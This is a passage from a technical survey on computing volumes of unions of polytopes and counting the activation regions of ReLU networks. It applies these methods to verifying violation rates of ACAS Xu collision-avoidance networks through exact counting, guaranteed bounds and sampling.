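No other disjoint DNF for the formula has fewer ANDs. The formula's values form a table with one row for each setting of the x's and one column for each setting of the y's. Each AND combines a condition on the x's with a condition on the y's, so its table has ones where certain rows meet certain columns and zeros elsewhere. Such a table has rank 1 (or 0 if the AND never holds). If the ANDs are disjoint, their tables add up to the table of the whole formula, so the number of ANDs is at least the rank of that table.

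We can bound this rank from below by swapping the table's zeros and ones. The swapped table for one pair has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), so its rank is 2. Each further pair doubles the rank, because the larger table is a product of these small ones, so the swapped table for n pairs has rank 2^n. Swapping back changes the rank by at most 1, so the formula's own table has rank at least 2^n − 1. Bova and Szeider (2017) use the same kind of rank argument for more general circuits in *Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation*.

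The same bound applies to boxes. The formula's ANDs become n boxes in 2n dimensions, and every box is a condition on the x's combined with a condition on the y's. Cutting the union of these n boxes into disjoint boxes therefore takes at least 2^n − 1 pieces. For 20 boxes in 40 dimensions, this is 1,048,575. The argument doesn't cover pieces with slanted sides, because they may combine x's and y's in a single inequality.

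Yet the volume of this union is easy to compute. Each pair fails in 3 of its 4 settings, independently of the other pairs, so the union fills 1 − (3/4)^n of the surrounding cube, or 99.7% for n = 20. The disjoint list is long only because it has a separate entry for every combination of cases.

Circuits avoid this by sharing parts. Let F_k be the formula for the first k pairs. Then

F_k = (x_k AND y_k) OR ((NOT x_k OR (x_k AND NOT y_k)) AND F_(k−1)).

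The counts for the two sides of each OR add because no assignment satisfies both, while those for the two sides of the AND before F_(k−1) multiply because the sides share no variables. If F_(k−1) has N satisfying assignments, F_k therefore has 4^(k−1) + 3N, and 20 such steps replace a million terms.

This works because each x_k appears next to its y_k. *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation* (Amarilli, Monet and Senellart, 2017) cites a proof that circuits of this kind need size at least 2^n − 1 if their structure separates all the x's from all the y's. The paper also shows that for some formulas no arrangement gives a small circuit. If a formula has no NOTs, each AND has few variables and each variable occurs in few ANDs, the smallest circuit of this kind is exponential in the formula's treewidth, a measure of how far its pattern of shared variables is from a tree.

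Less is certain when the arrangement of the variables isn't fixed. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) reports that some DNF formulas have no small circuits with exclusive ORs and independent ANDs unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, each containing the one before. It collapses if the classes stop growing at some level, which most researchers believe doesn't happen. Bova and Szeider still listed an unconditional proof as an open question in 2017.

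### When cutting is worth it

The table compares sampling with the worst case of cutting for boxes, using ε = 0.01 and ignoring constant factors. Cutting produces at most (2n − 1)^d pieces, the number of cells in the full grid. The self-adjusting sampling algorithm takes about n/ε² membership tests in any dimension.

| Boxes | Pieces, d = 2 | Pieces, d = 3 | Pieces, d = 10 | Sampling tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
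| 10 | 361 | 6,859 | 6 × 10^12 | 10^5 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^4 | 8 × 10^6 | 10^23 | 10^6 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^6 | 8 × 10^9 | 10^33 | 10^7 |

In two dimensions, computing the exact area by cutting takes about as much work as estimating it to within 1% by sampling, or less. In three dimensions, this is true in the worst case only for up to a few dozen boxes, and in ten dimensions we can rely on cutting only if the boxes hardly overlap. Cutting compares better when we need more accuracy, because reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the number of sampling tests by 100 but doesn't change the number of pieces.

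Chan's algorithm is the better exact method if we only need the volume of a union of boxes. Cutting is more useful for polytopes with slanted sides, which Chan's algorithm can't handle, and for tasks that need the pieces themselves, such as integrating a function over the union or finding the uncovered points. Cutting is unnecessary if the polytopes are already disjoint, as the activation regions of a network are.

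We can also stop cutting early and still have guaranteed bounds on U. After we have processed the first i polytopes, the total volume of the disjoint pieces is a lower bound, and adding V_(i+1) + … + V_n gives an upper bound. For the three rectangles, stopping after A and B tells us that the area lies between 14 and 22, which is enough for a verifier who only needs to know whether it exceeds 12.

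## The regions of a ReLU network and how many there are

The activation regions of a ReLU network are disjoint, so the time needed to measure its violating set depends on how many regions there are and how long each takes to measure.

### From a pattern to a polytope

As the first section showed, fixing an activation pattern makes the network affine and gives one linear inequality per unit. To write this with matrices, take a network with L hidden layers. Layer l has a weight matrix W_l and a vector b_l of constants, and h_l is the vector of its outputs, with h_0 = x for the input. Fix an activation pattern, and let D_l be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer l that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For every input with this pattern,

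h_l = D_l(W_l·h_(l−1) + b_l).

For a given pattern of on and off units, the output is an affine function of x with linear part W_(L+1)D_L W_L … D_1W_1. Each unit that is on gives the inequality u > 0, and each unit that is off gives u ≤ 0, where u is the unit's value before the ReLU. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove layer by layer that the inputs satisfying all these inequalities are exactly those with the given pattern.

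Their example network has two inputs and two layers of three units each. The first layer outputs p = max{0, x_1}, q = max{0, x_2} and r = max{0, −x_2}. The second layer outputs max{0, q − p − r}, max{0, q} and max{0, r}, and the network returns the first minus the second plus the third.

Suppose the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. Then p = x_1, q = x_2 and r = 0, so the values of u in the second layer are x_2 − x_1, x_2 and 0. The region consists of the points with 0 < x_1 < x_2, and the output there is (x_2 − x_1) − x_2 = −x_1.

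### Why two regions can't overlap

The regions are disjoint because every input has only one activation pattern. Adding their boundaries makes them polytopes, which may overlap. To find where, take two different patterns and the first layer in which they differ. Some unit in that layer is on in one pattern and off in the other. The patterns agree in all earlier layers, so this unit's u is the same affine function g for both. One region lies where g > 0 and the other where g ≤ 0, so the two polytopes can share only points with g = 0, which have zero volume.

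A program that replaces > with ≥ can list the same polytope twice. If g is zero everywhere on a region, both g ≥ 0 and g ≤ 0 hold there, so the program lists the region once as "on" and once as "off". This would happen in the example above, where the last unit's u is 0 throughout the region, and a sum of volumes would count that region twice. With the strict inequality, the "on" version is empty.

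### A network on the unit square

Let x_1 and x_2 range over the unit square, and let the network output max{0, x_1 − 1/2} + max{0, x_2 − 1/2}. An input violates the property if the output is at least 1/4.

| Units on | Output | Violating part of the region | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 0 |
| First | x_1 − 1/2 | x_1 ≥ 3/4, x_2 ≤ 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Second | x_2 − 1/2 | x_1 ≤ 1/2, x_2 ≥ 3/4 | 1/8 |
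| Both | x_1 + x_2 − 1 | x_1 ≥ 1/2, x_2 ≥ 1/2, x_1 + x_2 ≥ 5/4 | 7/32 |
| Total | | | 15/32 |

The last area is 8/32, the upper right quarter of the square, minus 1/32 for a triangle. This violating set, like that of the tiny network in the first section, is not convex. The points (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) both give an output of 0.3, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.

We can also describe this set with overlapping polygons. The output is the largest of the four expressions in the second column, so an input violates the property exactly when at least one of these holds:

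- x_1 ≥ 3/4, a strip of area 8/32
- x_2 ≥ 3/4, a strip of area 8/32
- x_1 + x_2 ≥ 5/4, a triangle of area 9/32

The areas add up to 25/32. Each strip shares an area of 5/32 with the triangle, and the two strips overlap only inside the triangle, so inclusion–exclusion reduces to 25/32 − 5/32 − 5/32 = 15/32.

The overlapping description is shorter because each polygon needs only one inequality besides those of the square. It works only because both units have a plus sign in the output. If the output were max{0, x_1 − 1/2} − max{0, x_2 − 1/2}, the point (0.9, 0.9) would still satisfy x_1 ≥ 3/4, but the output there would be 0. In general, we have to keep the inequalities that define each region, and these make the pieces disjoint.

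### Activation regions and linear regions

A linear region is a part of the input space on which the network computes a single affine function. It can consist of several activation regions, because a unit can switch on or off without changing the output. Stargalla and colleagues' example has five activation regions with positive area:

| Activation region | Output |
|---|---|
| x_1 ≤ 0 < x_2 | 0 |
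| 0 < x_1 < x_2 | −x_1 |
| 0 < x_2 ≤ x_1 | −x_2 |
| x_1 > 0 > x_2 | −x_2 |
| x_1 ≤ 0, x_2 < 0 | −x_2 |

The last three merge into one linear region, which is not convex. It contains (2, 1) and (−2, −0.5), but their midpoint (0, 0.25) belongs to the first region.

Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which give counts of 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 for this network. The largest count includes two flat activation regions on the line x_2 = 0. The count of 4 is the smallest number of convex regions that fit together face to face, with the network computing one affine function on each.

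Merging doesn't change the total volume, and it can reduce the number of polytopes we have to measure, here from five to four. But we usually can't expect it to help much. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that for almost all choices of weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions. One exception is when a whole layer is off, because the output is then constant whatever the earlier units do.

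### Counting regions with one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, each of the N units switches on or off at a hyperplane, and the activation regions are the cells between these hyperplanes. In d dimensions there are at most

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,d)

of them, by the formula that earlier bounded the number of pieces from cutting. To see why, call the maximum R(N, d) and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The first N − 1 hyperplanes divide the last one into at most R(N−1, d−1) parts, and each part splits one existing cell in two. Hence R(N, d) = R(N−1, d) + R(N−1, d−1), and Pascal's rule shows that the sum above satisfies this equation.

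For N = 50 and d = 5, the maximum is 2,369,936 regions, out of about 10^15 possible patterns. If N is at most d, the sum equals 2^N and every pattern can occur. For example, the network on the unit square has two units, two inputs and four regions.

Hyperplanes in general position, such as randomly chosen ones, produce the maximum number of regions, and special positions produce fewer. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shows a network with two inputs and eight units that divides a square into 16 regions, while the formula allows 37. Eight different lines through a single point also produce 16. The network is a candidate for a function that proves a control system stable, and such a function must be zero at the origin. Yarbrough and colleagues note that many of the hyperplanes therefore tend to pass through the origin.

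### Folding the input

Deeper networks can have far more regions than shallower ones with the same number of units. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) showed this. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) strengthened the result in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* by describing each layer as a fold of its input space.

For a simple fold, take one input x between 0 and 1 and compute

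max{0, 2x} − max{0, 4x − 2}.

The result rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half, so whatever the next layer does with values between 0 and 1 happens twice, once in each half. Repeating the fold through L layers of two units each produces 2^L regions. Twenty units in ten layers give 1,024 regions, compared with at most 21 for twenty units in one layer.

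For a network with d inputs and n units per layer, Montúfar and colleagues divide each layer's units into d groups, each of which folds one axis. Every layer except the last multiplies the number of regions by ⌊n/d⌋^d, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam increase this factor to (⌊n/d⌋ + 1)^d for layers with at least 3d units in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

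Within each region formed by the earlier layers, the next layer's units switch at hyperplanes, so the total number of regions is at most the product of the one-layer formulas. With n units in each of L layers and d fixed, this upper bound grows like n^(Ld), as does the number of regions from folding. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) also derives matching upper and lower bounds on this growth for fixed depth and input dimension.

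### Narrow layers

Serra and colleagues tighten the product by tracking how many units are on. If only j units of a layer are on in some region, the layer's outputs there vary in at most j dimensions. The next layer's hyperplanes can divide that region into no more pieces than they could divide a j-dimensional space. If no unit is on, later layers can't divide the region at all.

One of their examples is a network with two inputs and three layers of two units each. The product formula gives an upper bound of 4³ = 64 regions, which is also the number of activation patterns. Their refined bound is 30, and the network has 20 regions.

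The effect is strongest when the first layer is narrow. Serra and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers and 22 units in total on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their formula and the product formula give the following upper bounds for three ways of dividing the units between the layers.

| Units in the first and second layer | Product formula | Refined bound |
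|---|---|---|
| 4 and 18 | 64,768 | 9,109 |
| 11 and 11 | 4,194,304 | 2,449,868 |
| 18 and 4 | 4,194,304 | 4,192,510 |

They trained ten networks for each division of the units between the two layers and counted every region with pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact counts also depended on which layer was wider. With this many inputs, a single layer of 22 units can have 2^22 = 4,194,304 regions, so depth doesn't increase the maximum. Folding helps only when there are many more units than inputs.

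### How many regions networks typically have

The folding networks need carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick studied what happens when the weights and constants are random, as they are before training. For N ≥ d, they prove that the average number of activation regions in a large enough cube is at most

(TN)^d/d!

times the cube's volume. The constant T depends on how steeply the units' values change with the input and how concentrated the random constants are. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula.

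The case of one input shows why. A new region begins wherever some unit's u crosses zero. To cross zero many times, u has to rise and fall repeatedly around zero. Since the constant added to u is random, this is likely only if the swings cover a wide range, which requires steep slopes. With moderate slopes, each unit crosses zero only a few times over an interval of fixed length, so the number of regions grows in proportion to N.

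A less rigorous argument gives an estimate of about N^d/d! regions for the whole input space, which is close to the one-layer formula when N is much larger than d. Hanin and Rolnick tested this estimate by counting regions along lines and in planes through the input space. The table compares the estimate with the maximum for three layers of 32 units, a design they used in several experiments.

| | On a line | In a plane |
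|---|---|---|
| Prediction, N^d/d! with N = 96 | 96 | 4,608 |
| Maximum for one layer of 96 units | 97 | 4,657 |
| Maximum for three layers of 32 units | 35,937 | 44 million to 148 million |

Before training, the networks had close to the predicted number of regions, and training changed the counts little. On MNIST, the number of regions in a plane fell slightly at first, then recovered. Hanin and Rolnick also replaced some of the labels with random ones, so that the network had to memorize them, and trained other networks to memorize random points in the plane. The counts rose by only a small constant factor, even though more regions should help with such tasks. Different learning rates and initial weights didn't change this.

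The theorem doesn't guarantee small counts after training, because training could make T large. The experiments suggest that training usually doesn't, at least for small fully connected networks. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) applies a similar test to networks with up to 384 units, dividing the exact number of regions on a line by the maximum.

Low region counts depend on having few inputs as much as on having typical weights. When the number of inputs d is at least the number of units N, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2^N per unit of volume. For 96 units and the 784 inputs of MNIST, this is about 8 × 10^28. The low counts in planes therefore don't show that the full input space has few regions.

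### Finding the regions

The simplest method tries all 2^N patterns and uses linear programs to check whether each region has positive volume. It needs little memory but is infeasible for more than a few dozen units. Other methods mainly process regions that exist.

Hanin and Rolnick add the units one at a time and keep a list of the current regions. If a new unit's u is positive at some corners of a region and negative at others, they split the region. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) instead describes a search that moves from each region to its neighbours. Two regions that share a facet usually differ in the state of one unit. For each region, the search solves linear programs to find which inequalities form facets, then switches the corresponding units to get the neighbours. This takes about MN linear programs for a network with M regions.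 The violating set may have several separate parts, so the search must also pass through regions without violations.

Neighbouring regions can differ in more than one unit if several units switch at the same hyperplane. In Stargalla and colleagues' example, crossing the line x_2 = 0 switches both q and r. Yarbrough and colleagues designed their search to handle such cases. The search also divides the work among processors, since the regions inside one first-layer region don't depend on those inside another. They report that it is more than 150 times as fast as competing tools.

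Serra and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, with a variable for each unit that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A solver then lists all possible combinations of these values. To avoid counting a boundary as a region, it maximizes the smallest output among the units that are on and accepts a combination only if that maximum is positive. Huchette and colleagues mention that later work slightly corrected this formulation. They also describe an estimate that takes less computation, which samples inputs and records the patterns that occur. Sampling easily misses small regions, so it gives only a lower bound on the number of regions.

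### How hard it is to count them

Even with one hidden layer, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. The proof assigns a variable x_i to each vertex i of a graph and a unit max{0, x_i − x_j} to each edge. An activation pattern shows which end of each edge has the larger value, so it gives every edge a direction. A pattern occurs exactly when these directions form no cycle, and counting a graph's acyclic orientations is known to be #P-complete.

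For a triangle, the units are max{0, x_1 − x_2}, max{0, x_2 − x_3} and max{0, x_1 − x_3}. Two of the eight patterns are impossible. For example, x_1 > x_2 and x_2 > x_3 rule out x_1 ≤ x_3. The other six correspond to the six ways of ordering the three values.

With more layers, even telling whether a network has more than one linear region is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove this for two hidden layers by turning a CNF formula into a network. The network outputs zero everywhere if no assignment satisfies the formula. Otherwise, its output has a small peak near each corner of the unit cube that represents a satisfying assignment. With a third hidden layer, they can give every peak exactly 2^d linear pieces, so a formula with k satisfying assignments produces 1 + k·2^d linear regions under one of the definitions. An unsatisfiable formula therefore gives 1 region and a satisfiable one gives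 at least 1 + 2^d, so approximating the number of regions to within any factor below 1 + 2^d is NP-hard.

These results for deeper networks concern linear regions, not activation regions. The units in the construction switch on and off even when the formula is unsatisfiable, so there are many activation regions either way. It is hard to determine whether the output function is the same on all of them. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions for one hidden layer. They also show that, under ETH, no algorithm can count the linear regions of networks with two or more hidden layers in 2^(o(d)) steps, but this bound is no longer justified if the new 3-SAT algorithms are correct.

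### From counts to running time

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, is a common test case for verification. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes each network as having five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. The inputs are a distance, two angles and two speeds. The bounds above give the following numbers of regions for one network. The last column is calculated at one millisecond per region.

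| Estimate | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All patterns, 2^300 | 2 × 10^90 | 6 × 10^79 years |
| Upper bound on the maximum | 1.8 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^27 years |
| Regions possible through folding | 2.6 × 10^32 | 8 × 10^21 years |
| Typical number, 300^5/5! | 2 × 10^10 | 8 months |

The refined bound of Serra and colleagues is no better than the product formula here, because every layer is much wider than the input. The typical number is an estimate for random weights over the whole input space, not a count for the trained networks. A property of ACAS Xu usually concerns only a bounded set of inputs, which may intersect far fewer regions. The 2021 paper verified three properties by moving from polytope to polytope within such a set and solving linear programs in each.

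A millisecond per volume is plausible in five dimensions because most regions have a simple shape. With one hidden layer of 50 units, each hyperplane consists of up to 231,526 facets, and every facet borders two regions. The average region therefore has about 9.8 facets (2 × 50 × 231,526/2,369,936), compared with ten for a five-dimensional box. In d dimensions, the average approaches 2d as the number of units N grows, so most of a region's N inequalities are redundant.

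Finding the regions can then take longer than measuring them. The neighbour search solves up to 300 linear programs per region. If each program also takes a millisecond, searching 2 × 10^10 regions takes about 190 years on one processor, or ten weeks on a thousand.

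## Whether disjoint regions make violating volume easy to measure

The disjointness of activation regions suggests a simple argument about a network's violating set:

1. Violating polytopes from different activation regions don't overlap.
2. The violating volume is therefore the sum of their volumes.
3. Measuring it is therefore easy.

For some properties, several violating polytopes overlap within one region, so we have to split them into disjoint pieces before adding their volumes. The sum is then correct, but measuring the volume may still be hard because we have to find the terms of the sum.

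### Properties that can fail in several ways

Suppose a property requires class 1 to have the highest of three scores, and an activation region fills the unit square. In this region, class 1 has the score 1/2, class 2 has x_1 and class 3 has x_2. Class 2 beats class 1 in the right half of the square, and class 3 beats class 1 in the upper half. The areas of these halves add up to 1, but the violating area is only 3/4 because the lower left quarter satisfies the property.

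We can correct the sum by splitting the violating inputs according to which class scores highest. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* notes that a control network typically chooses the output with the highest value. Class 2 scores highest where x_1 > 1/2 and x_1 ≥ x_2, a trapezoid of area 3/8. Class 3 gives another 3/8. With m classes, each region contributes at most m − 1 polytopes. The extra layer mentioned in the first section makes the same split, because its units switch where two scores are equal.

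If two classes have the same score throughout a region, using ≥ would count that region twice. We avoid this by requiring a class to score strictly higher than every lower-numbered class.

For more complicated properties, we can cut the set of forbidden outputs into disjoint polytopes before looking at any activation region. The sets of inputs that lead to these polytopes are then disjoint too. Shared faces need more care here than in the input space, because a network can map a whole region onto one face. For example, the tiny network from the first section outputs 0 everywhere on [0,1]×[0,1]. If we forbid outputs y ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1/2 as two separate cases, we count that square twice.

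A common test property for the ACAS Xu networks, called φ_2, needs no such repair. Each network scores five possible advisories. As Marzari and colleagues describe φ_2, the score for "clear of conflict" must never be the highest when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A violating input satisfies four inequalities at once, so each region contains at most one violating polytope. The inputs that satisfy φ_2 form up to four overlapping polytopes per region, one for each advisory that can score higher.

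Approximating the pieces can also create overlaps. The diagonal of the unit square splits it into two triangles, but the smallest box around each triangle is the whole square, so the boxes' areas add up to 2. Shrinking the pieces keeps them disjoint. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) cuts the input region with planes and, in each part, finds one polytope inside the wanted set. These polytopes are disjoint, so their total volume is a lower bound on the volume of the wanted set.

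Branch-and-bound verifiers, which split a problem into smaller ones until they can solve each one, also keep their cases disjoint. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the usual split, which creates one case for each linear segment of a unit's activation function. For a ReLU, the two cases are the on and off states, so they are disjoint for the same reason that activation regions are.

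### What the sum saves

Once the pieces are disjoint, we no longer need the n/ε² membership tests that correct for overlap in a listed union.

Errors in the individual volumes also have little effect on the sum. Its relative error is never larger than the largest relative error among the pieces, and independent errors partly cancel. For 10,000 pieces of equal volume, independent random errors of 10% with mean zero produce a typical error of 0.1% in the total.

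This works only if we add up the violating pieces themselves. Suppose that 99.85% of a domain is safe and we know the safe volume to within 1%. If we subtract it from the volume of the domain, we learn only that the violation rate lies between 0 and about 1.15%, although the true rate is 0.15%.

The argument is nearly right when we have a list of the disjoint polytopes, which a network doesn't provide. With the list, we can approximate each polytope's volume using random walks and add the results.

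### Encoding a formula in a network

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has any violating input is NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues used the same construction to prove that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. It turns a CNF formula into a network with one input per variable. For each clause, the network computes

1 − max{0, 1 − s},

where s is the sum of the clause's three literals. A literal is x_i or, for NOT x_i, 1 − x_i. If all inputs are 0 or 1, this term is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. The output is the sum of these terms, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

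Marzari and colleagues restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, so their proof doesn't directly apply to volumes. When every input is 1/2, each clause has s = 3/2 and its term is 1. If the inputs could take any value between 0 and 1, the output would therefore equal the number of clauses at this point and everywhere near it, even for an unsatisfiable formula.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) gives a construction for continuous inputs with a single hidden layer. For d variables, each between 0 and 1, the output is

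y = |x_1 − 1/2| + … + |x_d − 1/2| − (the sum of max{0, 1 − s} over all clauses).

Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, since |u| = max{0, u} + max{0, −u}. The first part is at most d/2 and equals d/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The clause part is never negative, and for such inputs it is zero exactly when all the clauses hold. So y = d/2 exactly at the satisfying assignments.

These are isolated points with zero volume, but we can enlarge them by treating every input with y ≥ d/2 − 1/2 as a violation. For example, the formula

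(x_1 OR x_2) AND (NOT x_1 OR NOT x_2)

gives y = |x_1 − 1/2| + |x_2 − 1/2| − |x_1 + x_2 − 1|. The satisfying assignments are (1,0) and (0,1). With the new threshold, the violating set consists of a square of side 1/4 at each of these corners, so its area is 1/8.

The lower threshold never creates violations for an unsatisfiable formula, provided that no variable occurs twice in a clause. Let r be the sum of the distances from each x_i to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the first part of y is d/2 − r. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding every x_i to its nearer value gives an assignment that violates some clause. That clause's literals add up to at most r at the original point, so the clause subtracts at least 1 − r. So y is at most d/2 − 1, which is below the threshold. If the formula is satisfiable, y equals d/2 at a satisfying assignment and changes continuously, so it stays above the threshold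 in a small region around that assignment.

The violating volume is therefore positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A relative approximation is zero when the volume is zero and positive otherwise, so computing one would decide satisfiability. An FPRAS for violating volume would then solve every problem in NP in randomized polynomial time.

### Equal cubes that are hard to count

With a second hidden layer, we can also make the volume count the satisfying assignments. The first layer computes

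z_i = max{0, 3x_i − 1} − max{0, 3x_i − 2},

which is 0 for x_i ≤ 1/3 and 1 for x_i ≥ 2/3. With one more unit per variable, the network can also compute a penalty that is positive for x_i between 1/3 and 2/3 and zero elsewhere. The second layer applies the clause units max{0, 1 − s} to the z_i and passes on the sum of the penalties. The output adds all of these, and an input violates the property if the output is 0.

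The violating set then consists of one cube of side 1/3 for each satisfying assignment. If the formula has M satisfying assignments, the violating volume is M/3^d, which is 2/9 for the two-variable formula. Computing the violating volume exactly is therefore #P-hard, even with continuous inputs.

The cubes have equal volumes and don't touch, so their total volume is the volume of one cube times the number of cubes. Measuring one cube is trivial, but counting them is hard.

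Measuring the violating volume is still hard when we know that a violation exists. Roth showed that approximating the number of satisfying assignments is hard even for monotone CNF formulas, which always have at least one, and the network turns this number into a volume.

The volume of a union of overlapping boxes given as a list is thus easier to approximate than that of a union of disjoint boxes defined implicitly. The self-adjusting algorithm gives a relative approximation for the listed boxes in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for the disjoint cubes unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

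The proofs require the number of inputs to grow. If we fix both the number of inputs and the number of layers, the number of activation regions is at most polynomial in the number of units, so we can list and measure them all in polynomial time. This guarantee has little practical use for ACAS Xu, where the upper bound for five inputs and six layers was about 10^38 regions. If the number of layers can grow, the problem is hard even with one input. Repeated folds can divide the input's range into 2^d intervals, one for each assignment, and later layers can check the clauses.

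### Estimating the rate by running the network

A single evaluation of a network, called a forward pass, shows whether an input violates the property. This tests membership in the whole violating set, however many polytopes it contains, without finding the activation regions or correcting for overlaps.

By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 forward passes on random inputs are enough to estimate the violation rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The number of passes doesn't depend on the network or how many inputs it has. An ACAS Xu network needs about 13,000 multiplications per pass, so the estimate takes about 240 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second.

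This doesn't contradict the hardness proof, because you can't tell from an estimate with an additive error of 0.01 whether the formula is satisfiable. In the network with cubes, the violation rate is at most (2/3)^d, where d is the number of variables. This is below 0.01 when d is at least 12, so an estimate of zero is accurate enough either way.

Rare violations are the main weakness of this method. *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) states that detecting a violation rate of ν takes on the order of 1/ν samples. If 18,445 passes find no violation, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.016%. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion passes without a violation, or 50 minutes at a million passes per second, which is still practical for a small network. But for a formula with 50 variables and one satisfying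 assignment, finding the violating cube takes an average of 7 × 10^23 passes, or about 23 billion years at the same speed.

Sampling also reveals little about where the violations are. At a violation rate of 0.15%, 18,445 passes find about 28 violating inputs, which are enough to estimate the rate roughly but too few to map the violating set in five dimensions.

### Measured violation rates

Experiments on φ_2 compare exact rates, guaranteed bounds and statistical estimates. The exact algorithm of Marzari and colleagues repeatedly halves the input box until each part contains only violating or only safe inputs. If a slanted boundary crosses a box, halving always leaves some parts with both kinds of input, so they restrict the inputs to a grid to make the process stop.

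For three networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five or ten inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

The approximate method, CountingProVe, cuts the domain near the median of some sampled violations and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until it can count the violations in the remaining box, then scales the count up. A violating input remains after s cuts with probability 2^(−s), wherever the cuts are, so the scaled count is correct on average. The method lowers each estimate slightly and takes the smallest of 350 runs, which gives a lower bound with at least 99% confidence. Applying the method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violations.

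On 34 ACAS Xu networks, the resulting intervals averaged 2.83 percentage points wide and took about four hours each to compute. Plain sampling would have done better, since by Hoeffding's inequality 26,492 forward passes give an interval two points wide with 99% confidence. CountingProVe's settings for these networks use three million samples just to choose where to cut.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes bounds that hold with certainty. Its algorithm also divides the domain into boxes. For each box, it calculates an interval that contains all the network's outputs there. If this interval shows that the whole box is violating or safe, the algorithm adds the box to the corresponding share. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two. The violating share is a lower bound on the violation rate, and one minus the safe share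 is an upper bound.

The table shows their results for φ_2 under uniformly distributed inputs, with rates in percent. The last column gives the standard error in percentage points, calculated from the exact rate.

| Network | Guaranteed bounds after 10 seconds | Guaranteed bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate | Standard error of 18,445 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N_4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.43 | 8 h 46 min | 0.09 |
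| N_4,9 | 0.00 to 3.31 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.15 | 12 h 21 min | 0.03 |
| N_5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 2.20 | 4 h 35 min | 0.11 |

The exact times come from an earlier paper that used more powerful hardware, so the table probably understates the advantage of stopping with bounds. For all three networks, less than a second of sampling gives a typical error well below the width of the one-hour bounds, but the bounds are certain to contain the true volume. For N_4,9, the one-hour bounds also prove that violations fill at least 0.08% of the domain, which the ten-second bounds don't show.

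*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that a statistical estimator called RoMA came within 1% of exact counts. If this means one percentage point, that agreement isn't a demanding test for rates like these, since an estimate of zero for N_4,9 would be off by only 0.15 points.

Boetius and colleagues use boxes because their volumes are easy to compute. The best yes-or-no verifiers instead split on whether a unit is on or off, but Boetius and colleagues point out that integrating over the resulting regions takes a lot of computation. Splitting into fewer pieces can therefore require more computation for each piece.

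Polytopes should have an advantage over boxes when only two inputs vary. A network with 64 units has about 2,000 activation regions in a plane by Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, and measuring 2,000 polygons should take seconds. But a program that uses polytopes can still be slower than one that uses boxes. Boetius and colleagues compared their box-based algorithm with SpaceScanner, which uses disjoint polytopes, on 125 problems in which two inputs of an ACAS Xu network vary. Their algorithm took 21 seconds on average, while SpaceScanner's published average was 33 minutes on better hardware.

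In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of boxes by choosing the cuts more carefully. They sample inputs, keep mostly those whose outputs lie near the safety boundary, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree's cuts tend to follow the boundary and leave large boxes elsewhere. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the method gave guaranteed intervals 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide in 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, which enumerates linear regions, gave intervals 4.6 to 12.0 points wide in 145 to 747 seconds.

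These figures aren't comparable with the table above because Li and colleagues use normally distributed inputs and count an output as unsafe when the "clear of conflict" score is the lowest, not the highest. They report that basic branch and bound timed out after two hours on every network. That version always cuts the longest side of a box, whereas Boetius and colleagues choose cuts by their estimated effect on the bounds. A timeout means only that some undecided box was still too large, so the method may still have produced bounds.

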